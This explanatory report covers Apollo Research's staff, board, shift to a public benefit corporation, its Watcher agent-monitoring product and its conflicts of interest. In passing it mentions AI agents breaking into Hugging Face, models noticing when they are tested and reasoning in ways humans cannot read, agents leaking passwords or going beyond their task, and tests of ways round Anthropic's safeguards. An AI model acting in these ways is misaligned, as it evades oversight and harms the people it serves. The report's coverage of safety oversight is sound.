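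Location also helps. In 2025 Apollo's office was in the same building as the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. MATS scholars on the 2024 London extension worked at LISA, where Apollo was one of the organisations giving regular Thursday talks, so Apollo's staff could get to know scholars they did not mentor.

Only Højmark's hiring clearly fits the pattern of a mentor hiring their own scholar. Most of the others had mentors elsewhere, so Apollo would have had to judge them by their papers, their references and its own interviews. MATS has helped Apollo more by training researchers and connecting it with them than by letting it try them out before hiring.

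The network is rather small, though. Evans mentored both Balesni and Meinke, and in April 2024 he became one of Apollo's first three official advisers. Hobbhahn and Meinke both did their doctorates at Tübingen. Van der Weij and Hofstätter had written a paper together before joining. People with such ties can start work quickly because they already share methods and vocabulary, but they may also share blind spots. This is a particular concern for an evaluator, whose job is to notice what a developer's own staff have missed. Apollo also checks twice during hiring that candidates care about its mission, which probably filters out some people who doubt that scheming is a serious risk and who might be good at finding flaws in its experiments.

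Apollo Research also looks for staff outside AI safety. In a 2026 hiring post, it wrote that a "formal AI safety background is not required". Its research advertisements welcome self-taught candidates, and the 2026 one seeks skills from fields such as statistical physics. However, it asks applicants for research roles to have direct experience relevant to scheming, deception, AI control or model organisms. They don't need a degree or a previous job in AI safety, but they need to have done some of this work, and a fellowship like MATS is an obvious place to do it. The lack of a formal requirement matters more for the product, monitoring and security jobs that made up most of the 2026 post, since an engineer could plausibly move into one from an ordinary software company.

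## Leadership, governance staff, operations and the board

Marius Hobbhahn has been Apollo Research's chief executive since the start, and Chris Akin its chief operating officer (COO). The other senior posts have changed more. The table combines Apollo Research's 2023 announcement and hiring post with its December 2024 update and 2026 team pages. Meinke's latest title comes from EconoTimes.

| Person | 2023 | December 2024 | January 2026 | Second half of 2026 |
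|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marius Hobbhahn | Director and CEO | CEO | CEO | CEO |
| Chris Akin | COO | COO | COO | COO |
| Lee Sharkey | Research and strategy lead, then chief strategy officer | Chief strategy officer | Not listed | Not listed |
| Charlotte Stix | Not a starting member | Head of AI governance | Head of AI governance | Chief governance officer |
| Alexander Meinke | Not a starting member | Evaluator | Member of technical staff | Head of research |

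Nobody seems to have taken over Sharkey's strategy post, and neither of the 2026 team pages lists a strategy officer. His first title covered both research and strategy, and Meinke now has the research half. Strategy has presumably gone to Hobbhahn, though Apollo has not said so. The post was therefore empty when Apollo announced two of its biggest strategic decisions, to become a company and to put the science of scheming ahead of evaluations.

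Akin runs operations and Stix runs the governance team. Meinke is responsible for research and has spoken for Apollo in its dispute with OpenAI over the embedded evaluators. In late 2024 Hobbhahn managed the evaluations team, and a later job advertisement, *Applied Control Researcher*, describes him as also leading the work on monitoring.

### Hobbhahn's public role

Hobbhahn also speaks for Apollo in public, and on 30 September 2026 he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on "rogue AI". The hearing's main example was the July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that he recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring during training, testing and use. He also wanted developers to preserve people's ability to inspect how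 models reason.

That last request matters a lot for Apollo's work, because its researchers look for scheming partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far AI systems were from communicating in a way people could no longer clearly interpret. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months," and said researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English that they could not fully understand. Developers could train other models to interpret this, but he thought that would be "very brittle".

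In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, written the same day as his testimony, Hobbhahn (2026) argued that models' capabilities are outpacing researchers' ability to align them. In one test, Anthropic's model Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. It made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures support his claim about capabilities, but his claim about alignment rests more on findings like the unreadable reasoning.

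### The governance team

Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir was the governance team's first full-time hire, and she was no longer on the team page by January 2026. In its first year, the team spent much of its time responding to governments. Apollo Research says the team published recommendations for the UK's AI Safety Summit and for the new UK AI Safety Institute. It also answered requests for information from the US standards agency NIST, from Singapore and from the United Nations, and met congressional staff in Washington.

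By December 2024 Stix was head of AI governance. Both 2026 team pages list three researchers besides her: Matteo Pistillo, a senior AI governance researcher, and Alejandro Ortega and Annika Hallensleben, who work on AI policy. Stix led the chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In its May 2026 update, Apollo Research credits the team as a whole for the rest of the output, so it is hard to tell who did what.

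Much of that output concerns internal deployment, meaning AI companies' use of their own models, often before anyone outside has access. The governance team planned to study this as early as May 2024. It has since published a primer, *Behind Closed Doors*, and a chapter on how the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. It also wrote an article for TIME with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The team was working on the problem well before Apollo's evaluators went into OpenAI.

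In another governance paper, Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models can increasingly detect when someone is testing them. The team planned to focus for the rest of 2026 on automated AI research, especially on how people might hand over important decisions to AI systems.

The team now pays more attention to the United States. In December 2025 Apollo Research (2025) picked out seven provisions on AI security in the annual US defence bill and linked them to its work on misalignment. That month it also advertised its first job in Washington, for a specialist to expand its existing relationships with US intelligence agencies. In May 2026 it said it would open a Washington office in June because the US government had become much more interested in its work.

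### Operations, legal and security staff

Joping Chai is the people and operations manager, and Jasvin Kaur is an operations generalist. By July 2026 Umar Akhtar had joined them as senior finance manager, according to Apollo Research's *About* page. Between January and July that year, the technical staff grew from 12 to 27 people and operations, including Akin, grew from three to four, while the governance team stayed at four.

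Apollo had no full-time lawyer until at least the end of 2025. Joping's *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* (2025) advertised the job on 15 December, along with the Washington job. The lawyer would build Apollo's legal and compliance work from scratch across the UK, the US and the EU, and could later become its in-house counsel. Apollo announced five weeks after the post that it was becoming a company, so it probably relied on outside lawyers for most of that change. Nobody on the July team page had a legal title.

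Security is unusually important for an organisation of this size because Apollo Research handles AI companies' unreleased models. Apollo listed Tzach Horowitz as chief information security officer in January 2026, but he was not on the July page. It later advertised for more security staff, writing in its *Security Engineer* advertisement that the team exists to protect the trust that AI companies place in Apollo. Apollo's staff also put around 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text) through AI agents each month, which makes it "both a target and a testbed". In another 2026 hiring post, Apollo wrote that it needed to defend itself against "external and internal, human and non-human adversaries".

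### The missing advisers

For about its first nine months, Apollo talked regularly to outside experts but had no official advisers. It later called this a mistake, because advisers with a clearly defined role would have given it better and more detailed feedback. For example, an adviser who had agreed to confidentiality could have examined the interpretability team's secret method without Apollo having to publish it.

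By April 2024 there were three official advisers, and Apollo met them regularly:

- Tom McGrath, an interpretability researcher.
- Owain Evans, the MATS mentor, who now directs the research group Truthful AI.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting the future of AI at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit.

Apollo said it had already benefited from their advice. By January 2026 McGrath was no longer listed, and Apollo had added David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, and Yan-David Erlich, a general partner at the investment firm B Capital. Erlich's background is in business rather than AI safety research, which fits Apollo's plans to become a company.

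### From sponsored project to company

Apollo left its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, much later than planned. In the 2023 announcement, Hobbhahn and colleagues expected to leave after 6 to 12 months and had not decided whether Apollo would be a non-profit or a limited kind of for-profit. In December 2024, Apollo reported that a separate body, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, had gained non-profit status in the United States. Apollo then expected to leave the sponsor in the first quarter of 2025, which would save money and let it design its own governance.

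On 20 January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Apollo gave three main reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet at scale as a non-profit. The AI safety field also needed to be much larger to deal with the risks. Finally, Apollo expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape.

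Apollo's trouble raising money probably mattered too, since the founders had said in 2023 that the choice of legal form would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available.

The new company needed the intellectual property that the non-profit had built up with charitable money. Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price. Otherwise, the company's investors could have benefited from work that donors had paid for. Apollo didn't disclose the price or name the valuer, so outsiders can't judge whether the non-profit got a fair deal. Apollo had not settled the non-profit's future, but said the non-profit would spend its remaining money on its mission, for example on the science of scheming.

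The company raised a seed round, a start-up's first large investment, to pay for product development. The venture firm 50Y led it, and the other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose the amount but said investors had offered more than it wanted. Philanthropy would continue to fund some of the governance work and research.

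The board has three seats. Apollo reserved one for a "mission director", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission before other considerations. Kokotajlo was the first mission director. Apollo hasn't publicly named the other two directors, and its July 2026 team page listed only Kokotajlo as a director. Founders and lead investors often hold board seats after a seed round, so Hobbhahn and someone from 50Y are obvious guesses.

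### Monitoring and the San Francisco office

The investors' money is mainly for Watcher, the monitoring product. By May 2026 Apollo had a monitoring team with a research subteam and a product subteam. The researchers develop monitors for coding agents, and the product staff turn the monitors into software for customers. Apollo then applies what it learns from customers' use to its research. The monitors look for immediate problems, such as an agent leaking passwords or going beyond its task, and more distant ones, such as scheming.

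Watcher has two parts. Watcher Live checks what an agent is doing in real time, and can block an action or steer the agent back to its task. Watcher Analyze lets a company look through current and past agent runs to find what went wrong. Security teams set limits that agents may not cross, and engineers configure the rest. In its 2026 hiring post, Apollo sought an engineering manager and several engineers to expand Watcher, which it said many organisations were using.

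Some of this work started with a grant. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the fund paid Apollo to build "black box" monitors for scheming, which watch an agent without access to its internal workings.

Apollo also opened an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The office had three people in May 2026, and Apollo wanted more than ten by the end of the year. It was recruiting there for scheming research and monitoring, and existing staff could transfer from London.

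### Profit and independence

In 2023 the founders were wary of becoming a for-profit because they thought selling audits or interpretability tools could give Apollo the wrong incentives. Ideally, they wanted philanthropic or public money to pay for everything. An evaluator that needs a customer's money may be reluctant to publish bad news about that customer. Apollo now also has a reason to exaggerate, because alarming results about AI agents could help it sell Watcher.

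The first of these problems existed before Apollo became a PBC, since the non-profit already had commercial contracts with governments and frontier AI companies. As a PBC, it also has investors, who presumably expect a return, and a product to sell.

Apollo has some protection against these pressures. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), published two months before the change, sets out four rules:

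1. Apollo does not accept work if its pay depends on the result.
2. It does not take separate grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Anyone with a financial interest in a company must stay out of evaluations of that company.
4. It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results.

These rules handle the most obvious conflicts of interest well. A developer can't pay Apollo extra for a good result or buy shares in it, and an employee who owns shares in OpenAI can't work on an evaluation of OpenAI.

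The rules don't cover product sales, however, so Apollo can sell Watcher to a company whose models it is evaluating. This could easily happen, since Apollo wants its first customers to be companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, Apollo Research (2026) writes that many of its principles build on independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. US law bars the financial auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services, but Apollo has published no similar limit.

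An investor in Apollo could also have a conflict of interest, because they might own part of an AI company that Apollo evaluates. The rule on financial interests applies to individuals taking part in an evaluation, so it would not obviously stop that investor from influencing Apollo through the board. There is no evidence that this has happened, but Apollo could reduce the concern by publishing its investors' holdings in AI companies.

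Even when Apollo's pay doesn't depend on its results, a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time or give Apollo less access. Apollo evaluates models from only a handful of frontier companies, so losing one would hurt it. The grant for scheming monitors raises a smaller concern, because the Frontier Model Forum is an association of AI companies, some of which Apollo evaluates. If those companies also pay into the forum's safety fund, their money can reach Apollo without any of them giving it a grant directly, and the published rule doesn't address this.

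The mission seat is a useful but weak safeguard. The mission director is one of three directors and can object to a decision, but the other two can outvote them unless the company's governing documents grant a veto, which Apollo has not mentioned. Apollo plans to add a second mission director only when the board has six members, so on a five-member board the mission director would have one vote in five. Apollo also hasn't explained who appoints mission directors or who can remove them.

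Kokotajlo seems a good choice for resisting pressure from AI companies. Testifying at the same Senate hearing as Hobbhahn, he said that he had resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He may be less useful against the temptation to exaggerate. He had advised Apollo for almost two years before joining the board, and he and Hobbhahn both expect that AI could soon automate AI research. A director more sceptical about these risks might be quicker to challenge an alarming result.

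Apollo said it would keep its product team separate from its research, but so far the separation looks incomplete. The monitoring team's researchers and product staff work closely together, and Hobbhahn has led monitoring while running the whole organisation. The researchers have also tested Anthropic's "auto-mode" for ways around its safeguards, and Apollo plans similar tests with other companies. These tests are useful for safety, but they put a team with a monitoring product to sell in the position of judging other companies' safeguards.

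Hobbhahn's Senate testimony shows how hard it is to separate these interests. He asked for more independent evaluations and stronger monitoring, and Apollo sells both. That doesn't make his advice wrong, since he was arguing for independent evaluations in 2023, long before Apollo had investors, and the Hugging Face incident was a good reason to want better monitoring. But lawmakers now have more reason to get a second opinion from someone without a commercial interest.

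The best evidence of Apollo's independence so far is that it publicly complained about its access in the OpenAI pilot, even though this risked its commercial relationship with one of its most important partners. However, it still took part in the pilot, whose terms it said fell short of its own standards. Publishing a finding that seriously damages a customer would be a harder test of its independence.

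Outside reactions to Apollo since it became a company have been mostly favourable, though they concern its work more than its legal form. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI's pilot but thought all four assessors, including Apollo, were good choices. He was more doubtful about Goodfire's independence, because its part of the pilot looked to him like contract work for OpenAI. Investors have also shown interest in AI assurance, the business of checking that AI systems are safe and reliable. The Norwegian certification company DNV has invested in a Juniper Ventures fund whose first three investments include Apollo.
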